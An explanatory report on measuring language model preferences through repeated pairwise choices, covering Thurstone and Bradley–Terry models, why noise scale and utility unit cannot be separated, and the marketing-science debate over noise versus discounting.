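# Telling choice noise from utility change when measuring what language models value

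## From repeated choices to utility numbers

Preference elicitation means inferring what a chooser values from its choices. With large language models, researchers describe two outcomes and ask the model which it would prefer. They do this for many pairs, and ask about each pair many times. A statistical model then turns the tallied answers into one number per outcome, called its utility and written u, which represents how much the language model values that outcome.

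Researchers have begun to compare these numbers for one model across different tasks, but the differences are hard to interpret. Suppose a model picks outcome A over outcome B 88% of the time when the question stands alone, and 73% of the time when the question comes up while the model is writing a Reddit post. A change in values could explain the drop, with the model valuing A less, compared with B, when it writes for Reddit. The drop could also occur if the model values both exactly as before but answers more erratically.

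The 15-point drop could also be due to chance, which more data can rule out. With ten answers in each setting, the standard errors are about 10 and 14 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a drop that size. With a thousand answers in each, the standard errors fall to a little over 1 point. But no number of answers to this one question can show whether the preference weakened or the choices became noisier.

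### Utility plus noise

A chooser with fixed utilities and no randomness would pick A every time or never. To account for a figure like 88%, random utility models add noise. Each time the question comes up, the chooser in effect adds a separate random amount to each option's utility and picks the option with the larger total. If A has utility 2 and B has utility 0, the chooser picks B only when B's random amount exceeds A's by more than 2. How often that happens depends on the spread of the random amounts, called the noise scale and written s.

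Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, state the idea in general form. If every option draws its noise independently from the same distribution, the chance of picking one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. The shape of the noise fixes the curve that converts the difference into a probability. Most work uses one of two curves. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve:

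P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)] / s))

When two outcomes have equal utility, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing either one. With a utility gap of 2 and a noise scale s of 1, it gives an 88% chance of choosing the higher-utility outcome. Either halving the gap or doubling the noise scale lowers this to 73%, because the formula depends only on the gap divided by s. A researcher who fits the formula to choices therefore recovers u/s, the fitted utility. The formula is usually written without s, which amounts to setting s to 1 and makes the noise scale easy to forget. Econometricians often work with the inverse, 1/s, and call it the scale parameter; a larger scale parameter means more consistent choices.

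Thurstone's model, which is the older of the two in psychology, uses the normal curve instead:

P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a percentage, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random amounts. In the logistic version, that standard deviation is about 1.8 times s, so utilities from the two models are not in the same units. If we work backwards from 88% and 73%, the normal curve gives fitted gaps of 1.18 and 0.62, while the logistic curve gives 2 and 1. The fitted gap shrinks by about half on either curve, but we can't tell why from either one.

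### From lifted weights to consumer choice

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, took the idea from psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical magnitudes such as weight. An observer who compares the same two weights on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), proposed that the perceived value of each item fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical value. He gave each item its own spread, which he called its discriminal dispersion: people see an ambiguous specimen of handwriting as better or worse on different days, and its spread is large. His law reads

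u(A) − u(B) = z × √(σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2r σ(A) σ(B))

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed percentage, σ is each item's spread, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. Nobody can solve this in full generality. If r may differ from pair to pair, every new pair of items brings a new unknown along with its new equation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases that differ in what they assume. Case III takes r to be zero, and Case V also gives every item the same spread. Whichever version he used with separate spreads, he had to choose one item as the origin of the scale and that item's spread as the unit of measurement.

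In the same year, Thurstone turned from judgments of weight to moral judgments. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs from a list of 19 offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. About 75% thought forgery worse than bootlegging. He converted such percentages to distances on the reasoning that a larger majority implies a larger gap. If 90% of judges call one crime worse than a second, and only 55% call the second worse than a third, then the first two are further apart than the second and third. Thurstone then checked whether the scale could reproduce the percentages it came from. For seduction against forgery, it predicted 83%, and the students' figure was 82%. Predictions for other pairs were off by 6 or 7 points, and a few by 8 or 9.

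Each student answered each pair once, so the noise in this study was mostly disagreement between people. Thurstone called this a weak point in his argument, since his law applies primarily to one observer who repeats the same judgment several hundred times. A language model comes closer to that observer than any student could, because a researcher can ask it the identical question in a fresh conversation as often as the budget allows. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) applied the method to countries, which researchers have since asked language models to rank.

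The logistic version has been derived several times. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that one item beats another equal to the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Taking logarithms of the strengths turns that ratio into the logistic formula above, with s equal to 1. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same model in 1959 from an axiom about choice, and in 1967 Thompson and Singh derived it from utility plus noise, using an extreme-value distribution for the noise instead of a normal one. Most users applied the model to subjects other than morality; Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* highlights food technology, marketing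 research and sport.

Economists took up the idea through Daniel McFadden, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2000. In his account for Access Magazine, McFadden credits Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak with the psychology he built on. He wanted to predict choices among distinct alternatives from their attributes, such as cost, and he used the random part to represent differences in taste across a population. "Noise", which in Thurstone's laboratory meant one person's wavering, could now also mean variation between people who each know what they want, and the same formula describes both.

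### How researchers elicit a language model's utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) brought the method to language models on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*, and later studies have mostly copied their procedure. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and collected choices from 23 models.

Every query is a forced choice, with no option for indifference. The prompt presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tells the language model to respond with one letter only. The researchers run each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, which samples answers from the language model's unmodified probabilities. They also swap the two outcomes and ask again, then pool the answers from both orders, so a language model that always answers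 "A" counts as split evenly between the outcomes. Pooling matters because a utility model with one utility per outcome cannot represent an advantage that comes from position. Makur and Singh point to the same limitation in sport, where these utility models struggle with home advantage.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about every one of them many times is expensive. Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs adaptively instead:

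1. They start from a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, query those, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet queried, they look for those whose fitted utilities lie close together and whose outcomes have so far appeared in few comparisons.
3. They query a batch of these pairs, topping it up with random ones if too few qualify, and refit the utilities to all the answers collected so far.
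4. They repeat the search, the queries and the refitting for a set number of rounds.

For the same number of queries, this gave more accurate utilities than picking pairs at random, because pairs with close utilities carry more information about the size of the gap. On the logistic curve, a fitted gap of 4 gives a 98% chance of choosing the higher-utility outcome, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. In either case, all ten out of ten answers will usually favor that outcome, which shows that its utility is higher but very little about how much higher. Close pairs are more informative, though their answers also vary the most.

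The last step is the fit. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome a normal distribution with its own mean μ and its own variance σ², and treat the distributions as independent:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

This is Thurstone's Case III. The researchers report the mean as the outcome's utility, and the square root in the denominator is the noise scale for that particular pair. They fit the means and variances to the observed percentages. To check whether the result counts as a utility function, they test how often the fitted means predict the majority choice on held-out comparisons, and they found that this accuracy is higher for larger language models. But predicting a majority choice only requires knowing which of two means is larger, so if the noise scale doubled for every pair, the majorities and the accuracy would stay the same.

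When the set of outcomes is small enough, researchers can skip the adaptive step. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios five times in each order, for 102,960 queries in total. This design needs more queries per outcome, but it collects the same number of answers for every pair, and earlier fits don't affect which questions come next.

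### What can change between contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairwise question but varies its context, meaning the task or wording in which the question comes up. It uses five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and a neutral version with only the question. In the four writing tasks, a line before the question names the task, and a line after the options tells the language model to reason within it. The language model may write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it chooses A or B. The paper fits a separate Thurstone model to the answers from each context, which gives five sets of utilities for each language model. Each set reflects both what the language model values in that context and how noisily it chooses there.

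An example with three outcomes can show what may have happened when two such sets differ. The example adds a middle outcome, M, to A and B. In the neutral context, the true utilities are 2 for A, 1 for M and 0 for B, and the noise scale is 1. The table shows this starting point and three ways the Reddit context could differ from it. All percentages come from the logistic formula, and B stays at 0 throughout for convenience.

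| | True utility (A, M, B) | Noise scale | Fitted utility (A, M, B) | A over B | A over M | M over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Common noise change | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| Uniform utility change | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| Relative utility change | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 73% | 50% | 73% |

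In a common noise change, the utilities stay the same but the noise scale changes by the same factor for every outcome, so all the fitted gaps change by the same proportion. In a uniform utility change, the noise stays the same but the chooser actually cares half as much about every difference. A relative utility change alters some gaps in relation to others. Here, A's utility has fallen to M's, while the gap between M and B is unchanged. All three changes produce the 73% for A over B. Adding M reveals the relative change, because no single factor converts the gaps in the neutral context into those in the last row. It doesn't distinguish the common noise change from the uniform utility change, because their rows of percentages are identical. Real contexts may combine these changes, with A losing utility while every answer also becomes noisier.

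Thurstone faced this problem in 1929 when he measured schoolchildren's attitudes to crime. For *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* (1931), he had 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, compare 13 offences in all 78 pairs and underline the one in each pair that deserved the heavier punishment. A week later they saw *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, and the next morning they filled in the same form again. When Thurstone plotted the new scale values against the old, twelve offences fell close to a straight line. "Gambler" lay well off it because the children now thought gambling much more serious, although he had chosen the film partly because it might make them more lenient. In a parallel experiment with a film about bootlegging, all the offences stayed close to the line. Linacre (2002), in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*, refitted the *Street of Chance* data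 with a Bradley–Terry model and found the same jump for "gambler", far larger than its standard error.

The line had a slope of 0.95, so the offences lay about 5% closer together after the film than before. Thurstone attributed this to boredom. He argued that children who filled in the form a hundred times would end up underlining almost at random while still thinking some crimes worse than others. He therefore stretched the second set of values to match the first before comparing them, assuming that the average true seriousness of the offences had not changed. The adjustment hardly mattered for "gambler" because the jump was so large. But the line would have had the same slope if the children had answered as carefully as before and had come to see the offences as 5% closer together in seriousness.

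## What pairwise choices leave undetermined: the zero point and the unit

Thurstone could not tell whether the children were bored or had come to see the offences as closer together, and more forms would not have helped. In his model and in Bradley–Terry, infinitely many combinations of utility and noise produce the same choice probabilities. Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Pairwise choices do not identify the zero point of utility or its unit.

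### The proof

Take any set of utilities u and any noise scale s in the Bradley–Terry model, and add the same number k to every utility. The gap between A and B becomes

[u(A) + k] − [u(B) + k] = u(A) − u(B)

so k drops out and every choice probability stays the same. Now multiply every utility and the noise scale by the same positive number c. The probability depends only on the gap divided by the noise scale, which is

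[c·u(A) − c·u(B)] / (c·s) = [u(A) − u(B)] / s

and c cancels. A chooser with utilities of 2 and 0 and a noise scale of 1 makes the same choices, at the same rates, as one with utilities of 2,000 and 0 and a noise scale of 1,000.

Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each outcome behaves in the same way. A constant added to every mean cancels in the numerator as before. If we multiply every mean and every standard deviation by c, each variance grows by c², and

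[c·μ(x) − c·μ(y)] / √(c²σ²(x) + c²σ²(y)) = [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))

Allowing the noise to be correlated does not determine the unit either. Bunch (1991) pointed out in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* that when the noise is normal and may be correlated, which economists call the probit model, multiplying the utilities by any positive number and all the noise variances and covariances by its square gives the same choice probabilities.

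Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, write w for the parameters of the utility function and σ for the noise scale, and define the class of all pairs (cw, cσ) with c positive. Every pair in the class implies the same distribution of answers, so no analysis of the answers can favor one pair over another. Li and Xu therefore treat σ as fixed instead of estimating it. They also exclude the limit where σ shrinks to zero and the chooser always picks the outcome with the higher utility, and the limit where σ grows without bound and every choice becomes a coin flip that carries no information about utilities.

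For Bradley–Terry, the zero point and the unit are all that is missing. Suppose that utilities u with noise scale s, and utilities u′ with noise scale s′, give the same probability for every pair. The logistic curve rises everywhere, so each probability corresponds to exactly one fitted gap, and

[u′(A) − u′(B)] / s′ = [u(A) − u(B)] / s

If c stands for s′/s and B stays fixed while A varies over the other outcomes, then u′(A) = c·u(A) + k, where k = u′(B) − c·u(B) is the same for every A. One set of utilities is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, just as a Fahrenheit reading is the Celsius reading times 1.8 plus 32. The separate variances in Thurstone's model raise a further question of identification, which a later section discusses.

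### What the choices do determine

The table describes one chooser in two ways. The second description doubles all the utilities and the noise scale in the first, then adds 3 to each utility. Choices cannot reveal anything that differs between the two columns.

| Quantity | Utilities 2, 1, 0 for A, M, B; s = 1 | Utilities 7, 5, 3 for A, M, B; s = 2 | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the outcomes | A, M, B | A, M, B | Yes |
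| Rate of choosing A over B | 88% | 88% | Yes |
| Fitted gap between A and B | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Gap A–M divided by gap M–B | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| True gap between A and B | 2 | 4 | No |
| Noise scale | 1 | 2 | No |
| Utility of B | 0 | 3 | No |
| Utility of A divided by utility of M | 2 | 1.4 | No |

B's utility could just as well be −5, so we can't tell from the choices whether the chooser regards B as good, bad or neutral. They also don't support the claim that A is worth twice as much as M, unless the researcher has some other reason to put the zero where it is in the first description. Ratios of gaps between utilities stay the same because the shift cancels in each gap and the stretch cancels in the ratio.

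Choices reveal this much only because they are noisy. In the standard theory of choice without noise, as Mazeika and colleagues note, preferences fix a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, so any numbers in the right order represent them equally well. With noise, a chooser that picks M over B 73% of the time and A over B 88% of the time reveals something about the relative distances between the options by how often it goes against its usual preference. In effect, the researcher measures every gap in units of the noise.

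That measurement depends on the assumed shape of the noise. For rates of 73% and 88%, the larger gap is 2 times the smaller under the logistic curve and about 1.9 times under the normal curve. The two curves differ more as rates approach 0% or 100%. For 73% and 99%, the ratio is 4.6 under the logistic curve and 3.8 under the normal. So "identified" here means identified given the curve, and the data must meet two further conditions.

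One condition is that the comparisons connect all the outcomes. Makur and Singh prove that the best-fitting utilities exist and are unique when a chain of comparisons links every outcome to every other, the utilities sum to zero and the curve meets some regularity conditions. Without such a chain, each separate group of outcomes has its own arbitrary zero. A researcher who compared sums of money only with each other, and numbers of lives saved only with each other, would learn nothing about how the chooser trades money against lives.

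The choices must also be inconsistent enough. If the chooser always picks outcomes in one group over outcomes in another, widening the gap between the groups always improves the fit, so no finite gap fits best. Software can still return a finite number if the researcher has limited the allowed range or added a penalty for large values. Li and Xu point out that the strength of the penalty then mostly determines the size of the estimate. More answers may eventually include an exception that settles the gap. Until then, the order of the two groups is clear, but the estimated gap is an artifact of the software settings.

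### Two contexts, two rulers

When a researcher fits a separate model to each context, each set of fitted utilities has its own zero point and unit, so the values cannot be compared directly across contexts. They are like readings from two thermometers with unlabeled scales. Converting between the two sets requires the ratio of their noise scales, which the choices do not determine.

In the earlier example, A, M and B have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the fitted gaps are 1 for M over B and 2 for A over B. Doubling the noise scale reduces these gaps to 0.5 and 1, and so does halving all the utilities. By the proof above, a study with 500 outcomes and a million answers could not separate these explanations any better than one with three outcomes.

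No single factor turns gaps of 1 and 2 into fitted gaps of 0.5 and 2. If one noise scale applies to all the outcomes in each context, the relative utilities must therefore have changed.

Even then, the choices do not show which outcome moved. All the accounts below produce fitted gaps of 0.5 and 2, and therefore identical data:

| What happened in the Reddit context | True utility (A, M, B) | Noise scale | M over B | A over M | A over B |
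|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M lost value | 2, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| A gained value and noise doubled | 4, 1, 0 | 2 | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| A and B both gained value | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 82% | 88% |

Suppose M stands for saving a life and A for curing a disease. A report that the language model cares less about saving a life when it writes for Reddit would be based on the first row. The same answers fit the second row equally well, and in that row the model cares about saving a life as much as before.

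Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out this problem for marketing researchers in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). Multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among several options. Researchers usually build each option's utility from attributes such as price, with a coefficient for each attribute. Fitting the model to one data set gives only the product of each coefficient and the scale parameter, 1/s, not their separate values. If two groups of respondents have the same tastes but one answers more consistently, that group's estimated coefficients will all be larger in magnitude. Swait and Louviere argued that researchers must allow for a difference in scale before they compare coefficients, and they proposed a test that does so.

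*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes how this mistake can lead a marketer to choose the wrong strategy. If customers in one market answer a survey more decisively than those in another, their price coefficient can be larger, and the marketer may wrongly conclude that they are more sensitive to price. Within a single group, according to the paper, mixing decisiveness with preference is harmless, because one factor multiplies all the coefficients and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. This helps explain why the formula's missing s rarely troubles anyone who studies one language model in one context.

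Comparing language models raises the same difficulty as comparing contexts. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively on average across pairs of outcomes, and took this as a sign of a more extensive and coherent internal ranking. Wider gaps between the utilities would produce more decisive choices, but the same gaps with less noise would too.

### How researchers fix the zero and the unit

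A fit has to return one set of numbers, so researchers add a rule that picks one member of the class. They most often set the unit by fixing the noise. Bradley–Terry software sets s to 1, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare likewise set the standard deviation of the noise difference to 1 for two-option models with normal noise. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". If s is set to 1 in two contexts where the real noise differs, that difference shows up in the fitted utilities, where it looks like a difference in how much the chooser cares.

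Makur and Singh set the zero point at the mean of the utilities by making them sum to zero. Other researchers assign 0 to one reference outcome. Standardising the utilities, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, fixes both the zero point and the unit. A researcher can also give two outcomes fixed values, such as 0 and 1, and then estimate the noise scale from the data, but Li and Xu caution that the scale has meaning only relative to those fixed values.

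All these rules describe the same chooser within one context, but they can give very different impressions when contexts are compared. The first row of the table below is the neutral context of the same example, and each later row is a possible second context. Each cell lists the reported values of A, M and B. The standard deviation uses the number of outcomes as its divisor.

| What is true in the context | s = 1, B at 0 | s = 1, mean at 0 | Standardised | B at 0, A at 1 |
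|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Noise doubles, or all utilities halve | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| A's utility rises from 2 to 4 | 4, 1, 0 | 2.33, −0.67, −1.67 | 1.37, −0.39, −0.98 | 1, 0.25, 0 |
| B's utility rises from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |

With s fixed at 1, doubling the noise has the same effect on the fitted utilities as halving every true utility. Standardising instead assumes that the spread of the utilities stayed the same, and so attributes the change to noise. The standardised values in the second row match those in the neutral context exactly, which is correct if the noise doubled but hides a real change if the utilities halved. Thurstone made the same kind of assumption when he stretched the children's second set of values to match the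 first.

Standardising can also make utilities appear to change when they have not. When A's utility doubles and nothing else changes, A's standardised value rises only from 1.22 to 1.37, while the standardised gap between M and B shrinks from 1.22 to 0.59, although the chooser values M and B exactly as before. A's rise increases the overall spread, and dividing by the larger spread shrinks every gap that does not involve A. Fixing A at 1 and B at 0 causes a similar error, because A's value stays at 1 and M's appears to halve.

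This problem shrinks as more outcomes are added, but one extreme outcome can bring it back. Suppose 49 outcomes have utilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a nuclear war has a utility of −10. If the war's fitted utility moves to −20 in another context, the standard deviation of all 50 rises from 1.71 to 2.97, and the standardised gaps among the other 49 shrink by 42%. On the logistic curve, both values imply that the chooser will almost never pick the war over an ordinary outcome, so the choices provide little evidence for one value over the other. The fitted values would then mostly reflect software settings, but the difference between them would look like a change in how the chooser values everything else.

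The choice of zero matters less because it never changes the gap between two utilities. It does matter when a researcher compares one outcome's utility across contexts. In the last row of the table, only B has changed, but fixing B at 0 makes A and M each appear to fall by 1. Setting the mean to 0 instead makes B appear to rise by 0.67 and A and M each appear to fall by 0.33.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change", one of their 50 outcomes, to 0 in every context. They rejected standardising within each context because recentring each one on its own mean would mix real shifts with a moving baseline. That objection is sound, but a single reference outcome can also move. If a language model valued "no change" by 1 more when writing for Reddit, the other 49 outcomes would all seem to lose 1, while the mean of the 50 would rise by only 0.02. The mean is the worse reference when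 a whole domain shifts. If ten outcomes lost 1 each, it would fall by 0.2. Trhlik and colleagues explain their choice by noting that pairwise preferences fix utilities only up to an additive constant. This is true once the unit is fixed, but a shared zero does not fix the unit. A change in noise common to all comparisons would therefore still stretch or shrink all the utilities measured from "no change".

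When a model gives each outcome its own variance, fixing the noise at 1 also requires choosing which outcome's variance, or what average of them, to fix. Suppose A, M and B each have a spread of 1 in the neutral context, and in the Reddit context M's spread doubles while every utility stays the same. Every reported utility gap halves if M's spread is the unit. The gaps shrink by 29% if the unit comes from the average variance, which rises from 1 to 2, and they don't change if A's spread is the unit.

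Some rules that look like conventions are assumptions about the chooser. Bunch counts the parameters for choices from a set of three options, such as car, train and bus. Three mean utilities, three variances and three covariances make nine parameters, of which the choices can determine at most four. Researchers must therefore fix the other five, but assuming that the three noises are independent can contradict the data. Independence implies that the covariance between the car–bus difference and the train–bus difference equals the variance of the noise for the bus. In Bunch's numerical example that covariance is −0.4, and a variance can't be negative. Setting the noise for the bus to zero instead fits the same data. Bunch also names published studies that tried to estimate parameters the choices could not determine. One of them left a noise parameter free in a model with only two options,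 where choices can't determine any.

Economists who study school choice often measure utility in distance instead of units of noise. In *Allocating Students to Schools*, Che, Grenet and He (2025) describe the common practice of setting the coefficient on distance from home to −1. A school's utility is then the extra distance a student would travel to attend it, and the researcher can estimate the noise scale in the same unit. But Che, Grenet and He warn that this does not make utilities comparable between students, because students cannot transfer distance to each other as they could money. Measuring a language model's utilities in dollars would raise a related problem, because dollar figures from two contexts would share a unit of value only if an extra dollar mattered equally to the model in both.

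## Whether weaker preference and noisier choice are different things

Every rule for fixing the unit of utility relies on an assumption about whether the model's preferences have weakened or its choices have become noisier when all its utility gaps shrink. There may be no fact about which assumption is correct. If one researcher reports that a language model cares half as much about everything when it writes for Reddit, and another reports that it cares just as much but its answers are twice as noisy, they could be disagreeing about the model or only about how to describe it.

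Choices alone cannot show whether a preference is weaker or the choice is noisier if two premises hold. The first is that choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale. This is an assumption of the model and could be false. For example, if a chooser ignored the question and guessed between the two outcomes on one query in five, no outcome would win more than 90% of the time, however large its advantage. Smaller utility gaps would not create such a ceiling. The second premise is that the researcher knows only how often the chooser picks each outcome. It fails if the researcher also records something else, such as a rating.

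Choices cannot distinguish weaker preference from noisier choice. This means there is no difference between them only if utility is nothing more than what choices reveal. In a 2010 debate in the journal Marketing Science, both sides assumed the difference was real and argued about the evidence.

### Snacks for today and snacks for next week

People who choose several items to consume later tend to pick a wider variety than people who choose items to consume right away. Earlier explanations relied mainly on shifts in preference. In *Future Preference Uncertainty and Diversification* (2008), Linda Court Salisbury and Fred Feinberg proposed that noise also contributes. People find it harder to predict what they will like next week than what they like now, so their choices for next week should be more random. A news report, *New model explains why we overestimate our future choices* (2008), quotes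 them as calling future preferences "intrinsically fuzzier". Salisbury and Feinberg simulated snack choices, varying how strongly people preferred some brands, how unsure they were about each brand and how much that uncertainty grew with delay. They then compared the simulations with choices by undergraduates.

Noise alone can produce variety in choices. Suppose someone picks a snack for today and one for each of the next two weeks, all in one sitting, and snack A has a utility 2 higher than snack B's. If the noise scale is 1 for all three choices, the logistic formula gives a 31% chance that the person picks at least one of each snack. If the noise scale is 2 for the two later snacks, the chance rises to 52%, although the person likes A and B as much as before.

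Salisbury and Feinberg followed the simulations with an experiment, reported in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* (2010). Participants chose snacks to eat immediately and snacks to eat one or two weeks later. The statistical model predicted each snack's utility from features such as its brand and gave each brand its own noise level. It also multiplied the noise in all choices for the future by a single factor, estimated at about 2. Letting the factor differ between one week and two weeks did not significantly improve the fit.

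The design controlled for several other explanations, including flexibility seeking, in which people choose a variety to keep their options open. Adding correlated noise, variety seeking or carry-over from one choice to the next explained nothing more. Salisbury and Feinberg concluded that noise may be greater in choices for the future, and that researchers who assume constant noise can mistake the effects of noise for substantive ones.

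### Discounting fits the same choices

The journal printed two commentaries with the paper. In the critical one, Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Temporal Inflation Parameters in Stochastic Models of Judgment*, agreed that researchers should stop assuming constant noise but doubted that the factor of 2 measured noise. They put two models side by side. If c is the extra factor, the chooser compares these totals for each snack:

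Growing noise: u + c × noise

Discounting: u/c + noise

Multiplying the second total by c gives the first, so the two models predict the same choice every time.

The second model is standard economic time discounting, in which something worth V when consumed is worth V/(1 + r)^t now, where r is the discount rate and t is the delay. Setting c equal to (1 + r)^t turns the estimated noise factor into a discount factor, and a c of 2 means people value a future snack half as much as one eaten today. In this report's terms, Salisbury and Feinberg found either a common noise change or a uniform utility change.

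Salisbury and Feinberg wrote that their factor was "distinct in magnitude and concept" from time discounting. Hutchinson and colleagues accepted the difference in concept but not in magnitude. Experiments with short delays often imply huge annual discount rates, because value drops steeply between now and the near future and much more slowly after that. A snack that loses half its value in the first week therefore need not keep halving every week, which would leave it worth less than a quadrillionth of its value after a year. A constant weekly rate would also have made the two-week factor 4 instead of 2. The steep early drop fits the finding that the same factor worked for both delays, though both models would still predict some further rise in the second week.

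Hutchinson and colleagues also objected to Salisbury and Feinberg's use of "uncertainty" for what the noise represents. Uncertainty is a belief about the world, while error is variation in the process that produces an answer. Most people are highly uncertain how a fair coin will land, but they consistently say that heads has a 50% chance. Likewise, someone unsure whether they will want chocolate or crisps next week may judge chocolate the slightly better bet and choose it every time. Conversely, a tired person who knows exactly what both taste like may answer inconsistently out of carelessness. A language model with little information about an outcome could therefore give the same answer in a hundred fresh conversations, and random answers don't by themselves show that it is unsure what the outcome would involve.

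### A test with ratings

Ratings offered a way to separate the two models. Suppose people rate two snacks on a single scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means indifference and higher numbers favor snack A. The utility gap starts at 2 and the noise scale at 1. If each unit of utility gap or noise moves the rating by 5 points, the models predict different ratings even when they predict identical choices.

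| | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Share favoring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for today | 60 | 9 | 88% |
| Choosing for next week, noise doubled | 60 | 18 | 73% |
| Choosing for next week, utilities halved | 55 | 9 | 73% |

Growing noise spreads the ratings out, while discounting moves their mean towards 50 without changing their spread. Hutchinson and colleagues looked for these patterns in published experiments where one group rated products for the near future and another rated them for the distant future.

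In one experiment, participants imagined choosing popcorn for a party, either the next night or six months later. One brand was better on features listed for both brands, such as kernel size, and the other was better on features listed for only one, such as being unlikely to burn. The mean rating of the second brand rose from 37.8 for the next night to 43.6 for six months later, while the standard deviation barely changed, from 18.6 to 19.1. Discounting predicts this pattern, in which the mean moves towards 50 and the spread stays constant.

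An experiment with potato chips went against both models. Participants would actually receive the chips, either at the end of the session or at the end of the semester. With the longer delay, the mean rating of the brand with the better unique features rose from 53.4 to 59.6, again with almost no change in the standard deviation (17.3 and 17.4). The share choosing that brand rose from 63% to 76%, although this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Neither a common noise change nor uniform discounting can move a choice share further from 50%. Hutchinson and colleagues favored a third model, in which people discount some attributes more than others, which this report calls a relative utility change. They drew on the theory that people think about the distant future more abstractly, which gives more weight to features that are hard to compare directly.

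Data from four papers gave 16 ratios of the standard deviation for the distant future to that for the near future. If noise doubled, and differences between people added nothing to the spread, the ratios should be about 2. They ranged from 0.60 to 1.21 and averaged 0.99, with seven above 1, eight below and one at 1.00. The choice shares fit a model with growing noise just as poorly. Of the 12 available pairs of shares, five moved towards an even split without crossing it, three moved away from it and four crossed it. Some of the changes were small enough to be chance, such as one from 52% to 48%, but another went from 29% to 58%.

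The order of people's choices also suggests that they were deliberately seeking variety. People who pick exactly two different snacks across three occasions can choose AAB, ABA or ABB, where A is their first pick. Hutchinson and colleagues cited an earlier experiment in which 55–75% of such people chose ABA when they picked all three snacks at once, compared with 21–35% when they picked one at a time. If A is the favorite and noise grows or stays level with delay, B should appear last at least as often as in the middle. Uniform discounting makes the same prediction, so neither account explains why ABA was so common when people picked all three at once.

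Louviere and Swait wrote the other commentary, *Discussion of "Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research"* (2010). They had warned marketing researchers about the scale parameter in the 1990s. They placed the original paper in the longer history of work on error variability in choice models, called its contribution seminal and recommended it as required reading for doctoral students.

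Salisbury and Feinberg answered both commentaries in *Rejoinder—Temporal Stochastic Inflation in Choice-Based Research* (2010). They agreed with most of the general conclusions and stressed that their result could reflect noise, a deterministic influence "or an amalgam", a point they thought readers might have missed. But they did not concede on the ratings test, and reported that their own meta-analysis of the critics' table was consistent with their original findings. They also pointed to differences between their experiment and the studies in the table, and discussed how people use response scales, how much tastes vary between people, whether consumption is real or hypothetical, and how immediate it is.

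Some of these points weaken the test considerably. Because the ratings in each group came from different people, their spread mixes one person's wavering with differences in taste. Doubling the standard deviation of the wavering would raise the total standard deviation by 58% if wavering accounts for half the variance, but by only 14% if it accounts for a tenth. Even a 14% increase is hard to reconcile with an average ratio of 0.99, whose standard error is about 0.035 if we treat the 16 ratios as independent. Immediacy may matter more, because Salisbury and Feinberg's noise factor separated "now" from "later" but hardly distinguished one week from two. The popcorn experiment compared tomorrow with six months from now, so on their account the noise might not have changed at all. The chips experiment came closer to an immediate choice, and its ratio was 1.01.

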